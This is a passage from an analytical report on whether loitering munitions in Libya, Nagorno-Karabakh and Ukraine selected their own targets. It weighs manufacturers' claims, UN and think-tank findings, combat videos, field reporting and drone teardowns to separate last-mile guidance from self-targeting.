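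Most of the headlines that followed kept some of this caution, including The New York Times's *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* and The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time without being instructed*. Others dropped it. National Public Radio reported that a drone "with a mind of its own" was used in combat. In the trade press, Trimble wrote in the first sentence of *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode* that a drone "may have attacked", but the headline presented this possibility as fact and attributed it to the UN.

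The retellings also added references to artificial intelligence, which the Panel's account of the fighting does not mention. Middle East Eye nevertheless cited the report for the statement that AI powered the drone. This detail most likely came from STM's own advertising, which journalists had looked up to explain what a Kargu-2 was. KPBS (2021), which carried the public radio story, wrote more carefully that the drone "purports" to use machine learning. Al-Monitor (2021) noted that the Panel had not specified whether anyone was killed. By early June the claim had appeared in a dozen places, all relying on the same two sentences, on which the United Nations declined to comment.

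Specialists disagreed about what the sentences meant. Kallenborn thought the report "heavily implies" that the drones had used machine learning to pick targets in the attack. Jack McDonald doubted that anyone knew which mode the drones had been in, and added that the same battle had involved howitzers and long-range missiles, so it was hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon. Ulrike Franke, of the European Council on Foreign Relations, saw little new in the event itself, since loitering munitions had been used in combat for some time. Franke thought the novelty was that a UN report had called them lethal autonomous weapons. Azerbaijan's use of the Israeli Harop as early as 2016 supports Franke's point about novelty, but that point doesn't settle whether a person or the drone chose the targets in Libya.

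UNIDIR concluded that it was "impossible to say" whether a threshold had been crossed. If the Kargu-2 could carry out every step of an attack and tell targets apart by details such as faces, as STM claimed, it would fall under most definitions of a lethal autonomous weapon. If it only locked onto and tracked objects through its camera, it was closer to a heat-seeking missile. UNIDIR guessed that the Kargu-2 was somewhere in between, with some ability to distinguish people from cars but unable to set priorities, adapt its tactics or apply the laws of war.

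That last standard is much more demanding than the ICRC's. A drone that attacks the first truck-like object it detects has no tactics, but it still selects its own target. UNIDIR's "in between" could therefore include a fully self-targeting weapon. The lack of evidence is a better reason for UNIDIR's refusal to give a verdict than the difficulty of the definition.

### Advertising, denials and one concession

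STM's advertising was the main public evidence that the Kargu-2 could attack by itself. In a promotional video from April 2018, which Bode and Watts examined, the company called it an "autonomous rotary wing attack drone" with autonomous and manual modes. The company also advertised a "fire-and-forget" attack through "entry of the target coordinates". This is closer to what a Tomahawk does than to self-targeting, because a person has chosen the place. The video also appeared to show software detecting a parked pick-up truck, which the drone then struck. It is unclear from Bode and Watts's description whether an operator approved the target before the strike.

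STM changed its wording after the UN report. It kept the phrase "fully autonomous" for navigation, but now wrote that the operator carried out the whole strike, "in line with the Man-in-the-Loop principle". It dropped "autonomous" from the drone's description, though it still advertised an automatic target recognition system without publishing its specifications. Bode and Watts judged that STM had most probably changed only its language and left the weapon as it was. The timing supports them, but they had no access to the software from either period, and a 2018 video is weak evidence of what was installed on a drone in Libya two years later.

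STM also denied the claim, but its statements did not quite match. In June 2021 its chief executive, Hakan Güleryüz, said that the company's AI served mostly for navigation and for "designating and differentiating humans, animals, vehicles". He insisted that the drone could not select a target and attack unless an operator pressed a button, so by his account it could recognize targets but not select them on its own. A company press release the following month limited the drone's autonomy "to navigational purposes only", which seems to leave out the recognition software. Shephard Media reported the denial under the headline *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Denying that the drone could strike autonomously is a stronger claim than denying that anyone had used it that way.

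Ismail Demir, the head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, rejected the accusation in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, but said of autonomous attack, "Technologically, we can put this capability on the field." He based his denial on procedure, saying that the Turkish armed forces had a clear mechanism for giving the final order and never engaged a target that they could not determine with complete certainty.

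The manufacturer said the drone could not do this, while Demir, the official responsible for buying it, said Turkey could but did not. Demir's concession that Turkey had the capability deserves more weight than the rest of either denial because it did not help his case. But it is vague, since he may have meant Turkish industry in general rather than the version of the Kargu-2 that reached Libya. An assurance about Turkish procedures also covers Libyan crews only if they followed those procedures. Turkey had sent military advisers, but the Panel did not say who operated the Kargu-2s.

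Later testimony supports STM. According to CEPA, a Washington policy institute, the Panel could not provide evidence of an autonomous mode, and an engineer who had worked on the Kargu said privately that its programming did not allow it to attack without human supervision. The engineer was in a position to know but had an obvious interest in the answer. "Supervision" is also a weaker condition than approval, and could mean only that a human was on the loop.

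The change of wording in STM's advertising may show only that its audience had changed, since the company had a reason to make the drone look advanced before the scandal and under human control afterwards. UNIDIR considered a contractor's claims of artificial intelligence often about as credible as a bad actor's assurances that a human stays in the loop.

### What would have settled the matter

An investigator would first have needed to identify a particular attack, with a time, a place and a target, which the Panel did not do. The best evidence would then have been a log from the ground station. If the log showed that an operator marked a truck on the screen at 10:04, that the link failed at 10:05, and that the drone hit the truck a few seconds later, that would be last-mile guidance. If it instead showed that the operator sent the drone to search a stretch of road and gave no further command,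 and that the drone hit a truck that had not been in view at launch, the drone would have selected its own target.

Other evidence could have narrowed the possibilities. A recovered Kargu-2 with readable memory might have shown whether the version in Libya had a self-targeting mode. Radio recordings could have shown that a drone flew without a link, but not whether a person had already chosen its target. Crew members could have explained what they did, as the sailors on the Bana did. UNIDIR warned that even examining the hardware would not always give a clear picture.

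STM and the Turkish government were probably best placed to obtain such records, but they offered assurances instead. There is good public evidence that Kargu-2s reached Libya, and fairly good evidence that the drone had some form of target recognition. This evidence does not establish that any Kargu-2 selected its own target there, so judging from this case alone, the share *m* of self-targeting attacks could still be zero.

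### Nagorno-Karabakh: plenty of footage, little about mode

Azerbaijan used large numbers of drones against Armenian forces in the war over Nagorno-Karabakh, from 27 September to 10 November 2020. Its defence ministry posted about them daily on its website, and screens in the capital, Baku, showed celebratory footage of them. Viewers could see many targets destroyed, but rarely how an operator or a program had chosen them.

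Azerbaijan had three types of Israeli loitering munition, and Bode and Watts collected what manufacturers, analysts and the press had said about each. The stock figures are estimates based on SIPRI's arms transfer records.

| Weapon | Estimated stock | Descriptions that suggest self-targeting | Descriptions of the operator's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harop | 50 | An analyst: it "autonomously homes in on radar emitters" | Manufacturer: the operator selects the target on a video image |
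| Orbiter 1K | 80 | Trade press, 2015: it scans an area, detects a target and destroys it | Press, 2018: the operator flies it or watches its video throughout |
| SkyStriker | 100 | Manufacturer: "fully autonomous" | Manufacturer: it strikes targets that an operator designates, and the operator can abort until two seconds before impact |

Elbit Systems, which makes the SkyStriker, called it a "fully autonomous" weapon that could locate, acquire and strike "operator-designated targets". If an operator designates the target, "fully autonomous" means at most last-mile guidance here. A company official described the operator's part as "really just dragging an icon on the screen". That may take very little judgement, but a person still chooses the target.

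The Harop is harder to classify because it can both home in on radar signals and carry day and night cameras. It weighs 135 kilograms and can fly for nine hours. A video posted online in October 2020 seemed to show one destroying a radar belonging to an Armenian S-300 air defence system. Azerbaijan also reportedly converted old Antonov An-2 biplanes to fly by remote control and sent them towards Armenian positions as bait. When the air defence crews switched on their radars to track the biplanes, Harops picked up the signals and dived at the source.

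If that account is accurate, the Harop's receiver found the radar, but either an operator or the weapon could have selected it as the target. An operator might have confirmed the radar on camera before the dive, as the manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, says operators do. Or the weapon might have attacked the signal directly, as a Harpy would. According to Watts and Bode, the company's smaller Mini Harpy can attack autonomously when it uses its radio receiver against a transmitting target, but relies on a human in the loop when it uses its camera against a silent one. If the Harop works similarly, its autonomy in each attack would depend on which sensor it used, and a video of the explosion would look much the same either way.

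Azerbaijan first used loitering munitions mainly against radars and missile launchers, and later against artillery, armour, supply lines and soldiers in assembly areas. Most of those later targets give off no radar signal for a Harop to match, so a person must have chosen them unless the Harop also had software that could recognise them in images. This is weak evidence that any self-targeting by Harops was more likely in the opening phase of the war, against radars, than in the later attacks on troops that alarmed many observers.

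The open-source research website Oryx documented destroyed Armenian tanks, artillery, radars and trucks from photographs and video, but its lists do not specify which loitering munition hit which target. About 4,000 Armenian soldiers died in the war, and no one can say for certain what share of them loitering munitions killed, let alone which mode the weapons were in. Oryx also recorded three SkyStrikers that had crashed and been captured, and pictures of a crashed Orbiter 1K (or a similar model) circulated online. Examining these wrecks was probably outsiders' best chance to learn what software the weapons carried, but Bode and Watts cite no such examination.

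Some analysts, including Franke, saw the war as a possible turning point on the way to autonomous warfare. That view has held up well as a judgement about cheap, expendable drones, but very little evidence supported it as a claim about who or what selected the targets in 2020. Bode and Watts concluded only that the degree of human control was uncertain.

### A catalogue of 24 loitering munitions

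The two wars prompted a more systematic study of loitering munitions. SIPRI's 2017 inventory had found only four self-targeting models in service. In April 2023, Ingvild Bode, of the University of Southern Denmark, and Tom Watts, of Royal Holloway in London, published a catalogue of 24 models. The models come from ten countries, with eight from Israel and four from the United States. At least 16 states had acquired some of them. Three were designed mainly to attack radars, eight to attack armoured vehicles and thirteen to attack people and unarmoured vehicles.

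Bode and Watts chose models from established and newer producers, as well as models used in recent wars. They included some that never entered service, such as the British Fire Shadow, and left out Iranian models such as the Shahed-136, partly because they lacked data. The sample covers a useful range of designs, but it was not random, so percentages calculated from it do not apply to loitering munitions in general.

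Bode and Watts described each weapon's autonomy in words instead of scoring the weapons as Roff did. Each entry has ten fields, including range, warhead, users and type of target. The last field covers autonomy under three headings: autonomous attack, human control over targeting, and autonomous flight. This separates the functions a manufacturer advertises from the role it assigns to the operator, so a reader can see where the two don't match. Bode and Watts drew on brochures, government releases, press reports, older catalogues and social media, starting with manufacturers and defence ministries where they could. Where they found nothing, they wrote "No Data Available".

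All 24 models appeared to have some automated navigation. According to advertising or other descriptions, at least eight had software to recognise targets or objects. Yet manufacturers presented most of the 24 as having a human in the loop, and a majority reportedly let the operator call off an attack. For example, WB Group, the manufacturer of the Polish Warmate, advertised a "fully autonomous attack mode" on selected targets while stating that the operator "has full control and bears full responsibility".

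Bode and Watts concluded from this that the weapons they examined appear to have a "latent capability" to select and strike targets without further human intervention. They worried that the operator's approval could become a formality if software had already done everything else. That concern is reasonable, but their figures don't fully support the claim about capability. They reported recognition software in a third of the models, and recognising a target is different from selecting one to strike. They also quote the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who remarked that what companies call autonomy in such drones is often just steering towards a target that a person has identified.

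The figure of eight also cannot serve as a count of self-targeting models. It leaves out the Harpy, which matches radio signals rather than pictures and is the clearest case in the catalogue. It also omits the Harop, the Orbiter 1K and the SkyStriker, although Bode and Watts suggest in the same study that target recognition software might enable these three to attack without human assessment. "At least eight" allows for such omissions, but the number is still not a measure of autonomy.

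Bode and Watts acknowledged that they had neither used the weapons nor watched tests, and that they did not know the rules under which armed forces operated them. They therefore could not say whether crews used any of the autonomous functions. Their catalogue is best read as a record of what sellers and governments had claimed by early 2023. References to artificial intelligence were rarer than the headlines of 2021 might suggest. Bode and Watts found them for only two of the 24 models, the Kargu-2 and the Lancet-3. Russia was by then using the Lancet-3 in Ukraine.

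## Terminal guidance in Ukraine, 2022 to 2025

Russia stepped up its Lancet attacks in October 2022. According to Oryx (2022), which compiled a list of the strikes, a reconnaissance drone would first locate a target. An operator then guided the Lancet to it over a radio link, which became the weapon's weak point. Kyiv Post's *What is the Lancet?* reports a Russian claim that newer versions carried artificial intelligence because Ukrainian jamming had been cutting the control signal.

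Ukraine's small attack drones had the same weakness. Most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers while watching video from the drone's camera. A jammer blocks the pilot's signal by transmitting noise on the same frequency. CSIS found that Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 110 kilometres an hour crosses that distance in about seven to ten seconds, so the pilot loses control just before impact, when steering matters most. Software that can steer the drone for those seconds removes much of the problem.

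Terminal guidance also helps when the enemy isn't jamming. Hills and buildings block radio signals, and the signal between drone and pilot can lag by two to three seconds. In that time a truck moving at 50 kilometres an hour travels 28 to 42 metres. Ukraine's own jammers also interfere with its drones, according to Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, the commander of its drone forces.

Fibre-optic cable offered an alternative to automatic guidance. The drone trails a cable that carries the video and the pilot's commands, and jammers cannot affect it. The Institute for the Study of War found that both armies struggled with automatic guidance in 2024 and early 2025 and expanded their use of cable drones instead. A drone that flies steadily through heavy jamming may therefore have a pilot in full control, so resistance to jamming is poor evidence of autonomy.

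### From the pilot's mark to the impact

An attack with last-mile guidance begins like any other FPV attack. The pilot flies the drone towards the target area and searches the video feed for a target, such as a truck. In the Fourth Law's demonstration for CSIS, the pilot then flipped a single switch, a red square enclosed the target, and software took over the controls.

From that point, one program finds the truck in each camera picture and another flies the drone. If the truck drifts to the left of the picture, the flight program steers left. Both programs run entirely on board and repeat this cycle many times a second. When the drone enters the jammed zone, the pilot's screen goes blank, but the drone still has its own camera picture and continues until it hits something. DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) compares the process to autofocus on a consumer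 camera, where a person chooses the subject and the camera keeps it in focus.

The pilot can often still intervene while the link lasts. With the VGI-9, which manufacturers described to CSIS as among the most widely used systems, the pilot can steer the drone towards a weaker part of a tank during the final approach. The VGI-9 also has a separate cruise mode, which holds height, speed and direction while the drone crosses a jammed area. Cruise mode doesn't involve a target, so a drone that keeps flying after losing its link may have no software for detecting or tracking targets.

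Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, explained in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* that a human selects the target and the software flies only the last 100 to 1,000 metres. At 110 kilometres an hour, that takes between about 3 and 33 seconds. A longer flight leaves more time for the scene to change after the human has chosen. In half a minute, a bus may pull up beside the target, and if the link has failed, the pilot can neither see the bus nor stop the drone.

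### Following an image and recognising an object

When the pilot marks the truck, a simple tracker stores that small patch of the picture. In the next picture, it searches near the same spot for the area that most resembles the stored patch, much as a Tomahawk's computer compares the ground below with a stored image. The tracker needs no information about trucks, so it would follow a bush or a garden wall in the same way.

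During the approach, the truck grows in the picture, turns and passes through shadow, so the tracker keeps replacing the stored patch with a newer one. If dust or a tree hides part of the truck, some background can get into the patch, and after a few more updates the tracker may be following the background instead. An error like this could explain why the Lancet in the January 2024 video swerved away from an armoured vehicle and hit debris.

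To build recognition software, developers train a program on many labelled pictures of tanks, trucks and other objects until it usually produces the right label. The program can then examine a picture that nobody has marked, draw a box around an object and label it "truck", with a score for how well the label fits. CSIS describes software from the Ukrainian company ZIR System that detects infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery, air defence systems and tanks. These labels give an object's type but not its owner, so a truck may belong to either army or to a civilian.

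Self-targeting requires recognition, because a tracker can't follow a target until a pilot or a recognition program gives it a patch of the image. Loading a picture of the target before launch and searching for a match, as the Naval Strike Missile does, is also a form of recognition. Drones with what the Institute for the Study of War calls machine vision could memorise a target's image and follow the target, but as of June 2025 they could not independently tell targets apart.

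The distinction between tracking and recognition helps in interpreting combat videos. A box that appears after the operator has framed an object requires only tracking, while a label naming the vehicle type suggests recognition, unless a person added the label. In both cases, a person may have chosen the target.

### The Lancet's green box

On 18 October 2023, a Lancet attacked what appeared to be an RM-70 rocket launcher near Toretsk, about 9 kilometres from the front. Defence Blog's *Ukraine raises concerns over AI-powered "Lancet" drone* describes a video of the attack, in which the operator first keeps the object inside a large square frame. A green border then encloses it, the words "target acquired" appear, and the crosshairs stay on the object until the strike.

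Russian Telegram channels presented the new Lancets as weapons that found their own targets. EurAsian Times' *Target Acquired! Russia's Notorious Lancet Kamikaze Drone Can Now Hunt Targets* repeated the claim, reporting that in two October strikes, including one on a DANA self-propelled gun, the drone had identified and struck its target without human intervention. The evidence was a faint green box in the footage and a statement by the channel Military Chronicles that Russia had already tested the technology in combat.

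In the Toretsk video, the operator framed the launcher before the software locked onto it, so the video does not support so strong a claim. Defence Blog, drawing on the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, concluded that the software helped operators with guidance but still relied on their input. This reading is better because every visible step fits last-mile guidance.

The Lancet-3's components do not settle how autonomous it is. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, studied the drone's foreign components and mentioned reports that AI processing modules allowed it to identify and attack targets autonomously. But it also cited Ukrainian officials who had noticed that Lancets struck while Russian reconnaissance drones were operating. This suggests that someone watching the reconnaissance video had usually already found the target.

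In February 2024 the journalist David Hambling wrote in Forbes that Lancet videos from roughly the previous two weeks no longer showed the green box or the words "target locked". He inferred that Russia had withdrawn the software because it was not ready. Three specialists consulted for Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn't* all considered this probable. One of them, Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory, had seen no independent confirmation and doubted that any could exist.

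Two weeks of videos is a small sample, and someone on the Russian side had chosen which ones to release. An update could also have removed the box from the screen without removing the guidance. Still, Russian sources had been eager to advertise the feature and had little reason to hide it if it worked, so Hambling's explanation is somewhat more likely than a change of display. A tracker can keep a box on a moving target without recognising anything, so Breaking Defense was wrong to write that such a box would require some form of object recognition.

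Later videos offered better evidence of recognition. In October 2024, according to SOFX, Lancet screens began to show the names of vehicles instead of the general "target lock" message. A plain tracker cannot produce such names. In May 2026, www1.ru's *"Lancet" with AI destroyed Western equipment* (2026) presented a selection of strikes by Lancets with IRRA, a "guidance and target recognition system" developed by the manufacturer, ZALA. The targets included a tank, two radar stations, three pickup trucks and a minivan. A list of successful strikes cannot show whether the software or a crew member picked out the minivan.

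The name "Lancet" therefore covers several generations of software. Evidence about a drone from 2023 is of little use in assessing one from 2026, even if the airframes look the same.

### Saker Scout

Ukraine's best-known early claim was about the Saker Scout, a quadcopter from a company that originally developed AI for small businesses. The claim was stronger than Russia's because it came from the developers and explicitly concerned attacks without a pilot. OECD's *Ukraine Deploys AI-Enabled SAKER SCOUT Drones in Military Operations* (2023) records that the defence ministry cleared the drone for use in September 2023.

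The following month, New Scientist reported that Ukraine was using the drone in an autonomous attack mode and called this the first confirmed use of a "killer robot". According to The Decoder, which summarised the report, a crew could also fly the Saker Scout by hand or use it for reconnaissance. In its autonomous mode it attacked only objects such as tanks, and there were no confirmed casualties. Hambling reported in Forbes on 17 October that the developers had confirmed autonomous strikes on Russian forces. Robophilosophy's *Autonomously Attacking Drones*, citing the same article, adds that the software could identify up to 64 types of military object.

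If the developers were right, the Saker Scout was a self-targeting weapon in combat use, and the share *m* of self-targeting attacks was already above zero in 2023. But the supporting details don't establish this. Official clearance shows that units could use the drone, but does not show which mode they used. Defence Connect's *Out of the loop* still went from the ministry's approval to suggesting that human intervention "may have been quietly removed". The figure of 64 types refers only to recognition, and a pilot could use the same software to highlight vehicles before choosing one.

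The only remaining evidence is the developers' statement. They knew how the drone worked and may have known how crews used it. But they were also selling it in a country that badly wanted drones that worked under jamming, so their statement, unlike the Turkish procurement chief's remark about the Kargu-2, was not an admission against their own interest. Stacie Pettyjohn, who directs the defence programme at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, told Breaking Defense that it was hard to establish whether the Saker Scout could find a target and decide to attack it, and that she was "definitely on the skeptical side".

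New Scientist pointed out that a drone attacking a vehicle could kill people without a human having given the order. Unmanned Airspace's *Ukraine deploying attack drones without human oversight?* called this argument somewhat spurious, because artillery shells and mortar bombs have similar effects. The explosions are similar, but a gunner decides where to aim a shell, whereas New Scientist claimed that nobody had decided which vehicle the drone would hit.

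Breaking Defense found no measurable effect from the AI in either the Lancet or the Saker Scout after more than four months of trials at the front. At about the same time, Pettyjohn's *Evolution Not Revolution* (CNAS, 2024) found that humans still piloted most Russian and Ukrainian drones. Both findings are compatible with Saker Scouts having carried out a few self-targeting attacks in 2023. The public evidence leaves that possible but does not prove it.

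### What Ukrainian officials and manufacturers told CSIS

Bondar's study appeared in March 2025. She had advised the Ukrainian government and used her contacts to interview officers, drone operators, officials and manufacturers. She explained in Nover's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that people at the front had told her articles about AI warfare bore little relation to what they saw, and she wanted to measure the difference.

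Her main finding, that autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield, rested on a demanding definition and doesn't exclude self-targeting by simpler drones.

Her more specific findings are therefore more useful. The AI on board Ukrainian drones was limited to basic recognition and tracking, and people still decided whether to attack. Bondar told Nover that a company could already build a drone that could find and attack a target by combining a recognition chip with a flight chip. The armed forces did not allow this, because the software still produced too many false positives. In one case, it classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but those involved concluded that they could not leave such decisions to a machine.

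In the terms used earlier, her account implies that *h*, the share of attacks with suitable hardware, and probably *s*, the share with suitable software, were above zero, while commanders tried to keep *m* at zero. Ukraine had no law against self-targeting drones, and Bondar described its almost official position as a need for whatever killed Russian soldiers efficiently. Commanders held back for a practical reason, the software's false positives, so they may hold back less as the software improves.

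The study describes ZIR System as pursuing full autonomy, but also says the company's product can carry out missions "to locate and neutralize targets within a specified zone" without communications. It is unclear whether this was a working mode or the company's goal. If it was a working mode, self-targeting software was already on the market in early 2025.

A secret unit would not necessarily have told Bondar about its drones in an interview, and Ukrainian officials had reason to reassure Western donors. But manufacturers usually gain from making their products sound advanced, and many of those she interviewed described modest ones. The study is good evidence that self-targeting was not routine in the units and companies she reached, though it can't exclude rare or secret use. CSIS later wrote that nobody had yet fielded autonomy from start to finish, and that Russia had come closest with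 its V2U drone.

### How many drones it takes to hit a target

In the most quoted figures from Bondar's study, automatic guidance reportedly raised the share of drones that hit their targets from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. If each drone independently has the same probability *p* of hitting, one hit takes 1/*p* drones on average. CSIS gives separate rates for most FPV missions and for highly skilled pilots, which allow a wider comparison.

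| Type of attack | Reported hit rate | Average drones per hit |
|---|---|---|
| Without automatic guidance, main estimate | 10–20% | 5–10 |
| Most small FPV missions, according to operators | 10–15% | 6.7–10 |
| Highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | 2–3.3 |
| With automatic guidance | 70–80% | 1.25–1.4 |

The calculation roughly matches the study's statement that one or two drones can now do what used to take eight or nine. The result is an average, so some targets take many more. At a hit rate of 10 percent, the probability that ten drones all miss is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Real attempts are not independent, because a jammer that stops the first drone will probably stop the second.

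The size of the improvement depends on the comparison. CSIS describes the guided drones as three to four times more likely to succeed. That is right for a baseline success rate of 20 percent, but from 10 percent the improvement would be seven- or eightfold. Guided drones would be only 1.4 to 2.7 times as likely to succeed as drones flown by highly skilled pilots. If the best crews received the new equipment first, part of the apparent gain came from their skill.

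The figures also come from informal sources. Several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed on them, but CSIS does not describe a trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without the software. A hit meant coming within a "reasonable" distance of the aim point, so a drone could hit a tank without destroying it.

It is also unclear which flights the percentages include. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, 60 get close enough for the pilot to mark a target, and 45 of those hit. The guidance software has succeeded in 75 percent of its attempts, but only 45 percent of the launched drones have hit, and the unit has used about 2.2 drones per hit. In practice, crews struggled even to bring quadcopters with machine vision within range of a target, one Ukrainian manufacturer stated in May 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War.

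The same manufacturer, which had tested the technology for almost two years, called it "raw". It worked better on fixed-wing drones than on quadcopters, had trouble following moving targets, and could not recognise targets 500 metres away through an FPV camera. CSIS gives an average recognition range of 1 kilometre in combat. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* said of the drones, "They can't hit moving trucks yet". Some of these differences probably arise because the sources describe different products and months, and companies updated their software often. The 70 to 80 percent range is best read as what good systems achieved in favourable conditions, and is too uncertain to apply to every drone with a guidance module.

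Even a perfectly measured hit rate shows only whether the drone reached the selected object. It does not show whether a person or a machine selected that object, or whether the selection was correct. A drone that dives onto an inflatable tank has hit its target, and a self-targeting drone could hit 80 percent of the vehicles it selects even if half of them are civilian buses. A rise in *p* from 15 to 75 percent is therefore evidence of better guidance, but it is compatible with any value of *m*, including zero.

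### Eighteen months of field reporting

Over 18 months, C.J. Chivers of the New York Times visited arms manufacturers, test ranges and front-line units, and he published his findings at the end of 2025 in *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone*. He could watch what pilots did with their hands, which combat videos almost never show.

One summer afternoon he watched a test by NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company that makes a guidance module called Underdog. A black SUV drove along farm tracks while a pilot followed it with an unarmed FPV drone. The pilot moved a cursor over the vehicle, selected "pixel lock" and lifted his hands from the controller. The drone then dived towards the windscreen on its own. At the last moment the pilot took back control and steered it away. The driver tried to escape for half an hour, but the drone closed in every time.

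This is strong evidence about one flight. A person chose the vehicle, software tracked it, and the pilot could still abort. At one point the software offered a lock on the van the pilot was sitting in. Such software will follow whatever its user marks. The New York Times also noted that the conditions were easy: daylight, low speeds, a clear view, and a single vehicle with no traffic around it. Early versions of the module could guide a drone over the last 400 metres, and by summer 2025 that had grown to 2,000 metres. At 110 kilometres an hour, a drone takes more than a minute to fly that distance after the pilot's decision.

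The article's main combat example is the Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Near the occupied village of Borysivka, Russian jammers had stopped two attacks on a warehouse that Ukrainian troops believed was sheltering a drone crew. A pilot called Lipa made the third attempt with a Bumblebee. His navigator compared the camera image with a map and agreed that they had the right building. Lipa flipped a switch. The drone lost its connection on the way down and hit an outside wall. Video from another drone showed the explosion, but not whether anyone was hurt.

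The attack is a clear case of last-mile guidance, because two people chose the building before the link was lost. The Bumblebee can also recognise targets. Pilots told Chivers that its software draws green squares around soldiers, bunkers and vehicles, often before a person has noticed them. But the Ukrainians who used it said a human still had to designate the target before an attack. The drone therefore had the recognition that self-targeting requires, but by their account they used it only for last-mile guidance.

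Other parts of the article rest on weaker evidence. The claims that Bumblebees had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by spring 2025 and had a direct-hit rate of over 70 percent with autonomous guidance come from a manufacturer's pamphlet. DroneXL (2026) then listed the rate among its key facts, as a property of drones in service. The rate is close to the CSIS figure, but it comes from a seller and may count only the flights that reached the guided phase. A captain in Lipa's brigade and other technicians said that AI-enhanced weapons tended to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control, which is hard to reconcile with the CSIS figures for skilled pilots.

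Better data probably exist, because several pilots said the Bumblebee's developers had logged and analysed data from combat flights to improve the software. Such logs might show who selected each target and whether the drone hit it. The developers have kept the data, and Schmidt did not respond to the newspaper's requests for comment.

Direct observation also covers only the people who agree to it. Lipa's brigade is one of the most technically advanced in Ukraine, and security rules allowed Chivers to identify soldiers only by first names or call signs. A visitor can see which mode a pilot uses in one flight, but not which other modes the software contains or what happens in units that refuse visits. Chivers reported that drones under full human control were still far more common and caused most battlefield wounds. This is an informed judgement about the front, but he did not use it to estimate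 *m*.

Software from the Ukrainian company X-Drone can guide a long-range drone to a distant area such as a port, identify an oil tank, warship or parked aircraft, and attack it. The software selects the target if planners send the drone to hit any oil tank at the port, but only has to find the target again if they chose a particular tank before launch. The founder's description fits both cases. He also said that the company's quadcopters could attack soldiers with or without a human in the loop, and that a remote pilot could abort attacks on targets the software had selected. If communications failed, nobody could abort the attacks, and the drones could find and attack targets on their own. Chivers wrote that it was unclear whether this was already happening.

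A drone manufacturer near Moscow examined a downed Bumblebee and reported in April 2025 that it could fly complex routes in complete radio silence, without satellite navigation or a human pilot. A second Russian report, 49 pages long and based partly on a Reddit user's photograph of a broken Bumblebee, concluded that the drone's use so far did not reveal its full capabilities. The Ukrainian crews said that they designated every target. Both accounts can be true, because a drone can fly without a pilot to a target that a person has chosen. But a reader who had only the Russian reports could easily have concluded that the Bumblebee chose its own targets.

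## What captured Russian drones show: the V2U and its components, 2025 to 2026

Ukrainian specialists examine Russian wrecks in the same way, and their government publishes many of the results. HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, runs an online database called War & Sanctions, which by January 2026 listed more than 5,350 electronic components from Russian missiles, drones and other weapons. Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense intelligence publishes data on new Russian strike UAV with AI* (2025) reports that on 9 June 2025 HUR added the V2U, a new attack drone that Russian forces were using near Sumy in north-eastern Ukraine. HUR said the V2U could search for and select targets autonomously.

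The V2U is a propeller-driven aircraft with a wingspan of 1.2 metres and a warhead of about 3 kilograms. HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, in effect said that it selects its own targets. Unlike most who had made this claim about a weapon before, HUR had captured examples to examine. It also had a stake in the answer, because it uses such findings to press for tighter controls on foreign electronics in Russian weapons.

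### Taking a drone apart

Specialists start a teardown by comparing the airframe's shape and markings with photographs and earlier wrecks. According to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), HUR matched the V2U to pictures from a September 2024 military open day in Kazan, though it was unclear which company had developed the drone. The airframe and warhead show what the drone was for but reveal little about its software. Similar airframes can also be used for different missions. *New AI-powered reconnaissance drone spotted on battlefield* (Hubina, 2025) describes a V2U with a slightly different tail that carried out reconnaissance and landed by parachute.

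Specialists then record each part's maker, model and serial number. A part's date code gives the earliest date the weapon could have been assembled. Ukraine uses these records largely to trace suppliers. *Ukraine Has Provided Partner Countries with Hundreds of Serial Numbers* (President of Ukraine, 2026) describes how officials pass the numbers to other governments. Like the UN Panel in Libya, a sanctions investigator can complete this work without learning what a processor did in flight.

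Labels can also mislead. The Open Source Munitions Portal (2025), a catalogue of munition photographs, shows a Russian Gerbera drone's modem labelled as an ordinary industrial model. Ukrainian military sources identified it as a much more capable device that can form a network with others. Accounts of the V2U differ on whether its computer sits on a Leetop A203 or A603 board, but this hardly matters for autonomy because they agree on the Nvidia processor.

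Radio links are more direct evidence of who controlled the drone. Specialists look for modems, antennas and SIM cards. A control link shows that a person could have steered the drone, but not that anyone did. The absence of a link is more informative if the wreck is complete, because a modem can burn or break off. An empty mounting without wiring or an antenna is therefore better evidence that the drone had no link than a missing modem alone.

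Specialists examine the computer by tracing its connections to the camera and the flight controls. If it cannot send steering commands, it can only record pictures or assist an operator. A computer that can send them might be steering the drone along a route, keeping it on a target that a pilot has marked, or choosing the target, and all three uses need the same wiring.

Stored data can distinguish between them. After copying the memory, specialists may find maps, a planned route, a flight log, and a recognition program with its list of object classes. The class list shows what the software can label, the attack rules show which labels trigger a dive, and the log may show what happened on the last flight. Encryption can make the copy unreadable, and a self-destruct circuit can burn or erase the memory chip. Some memory loses its contents when the power fails, and some drones may never have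 kept a log. But according to The Insider, Ukrainian researchers found unencrypted data on at least one Russian drone's Nvidia module, including terrain images and code listing the classes of object that its developers had trained it to recognise and attack.

### The modem that disappeared and came back

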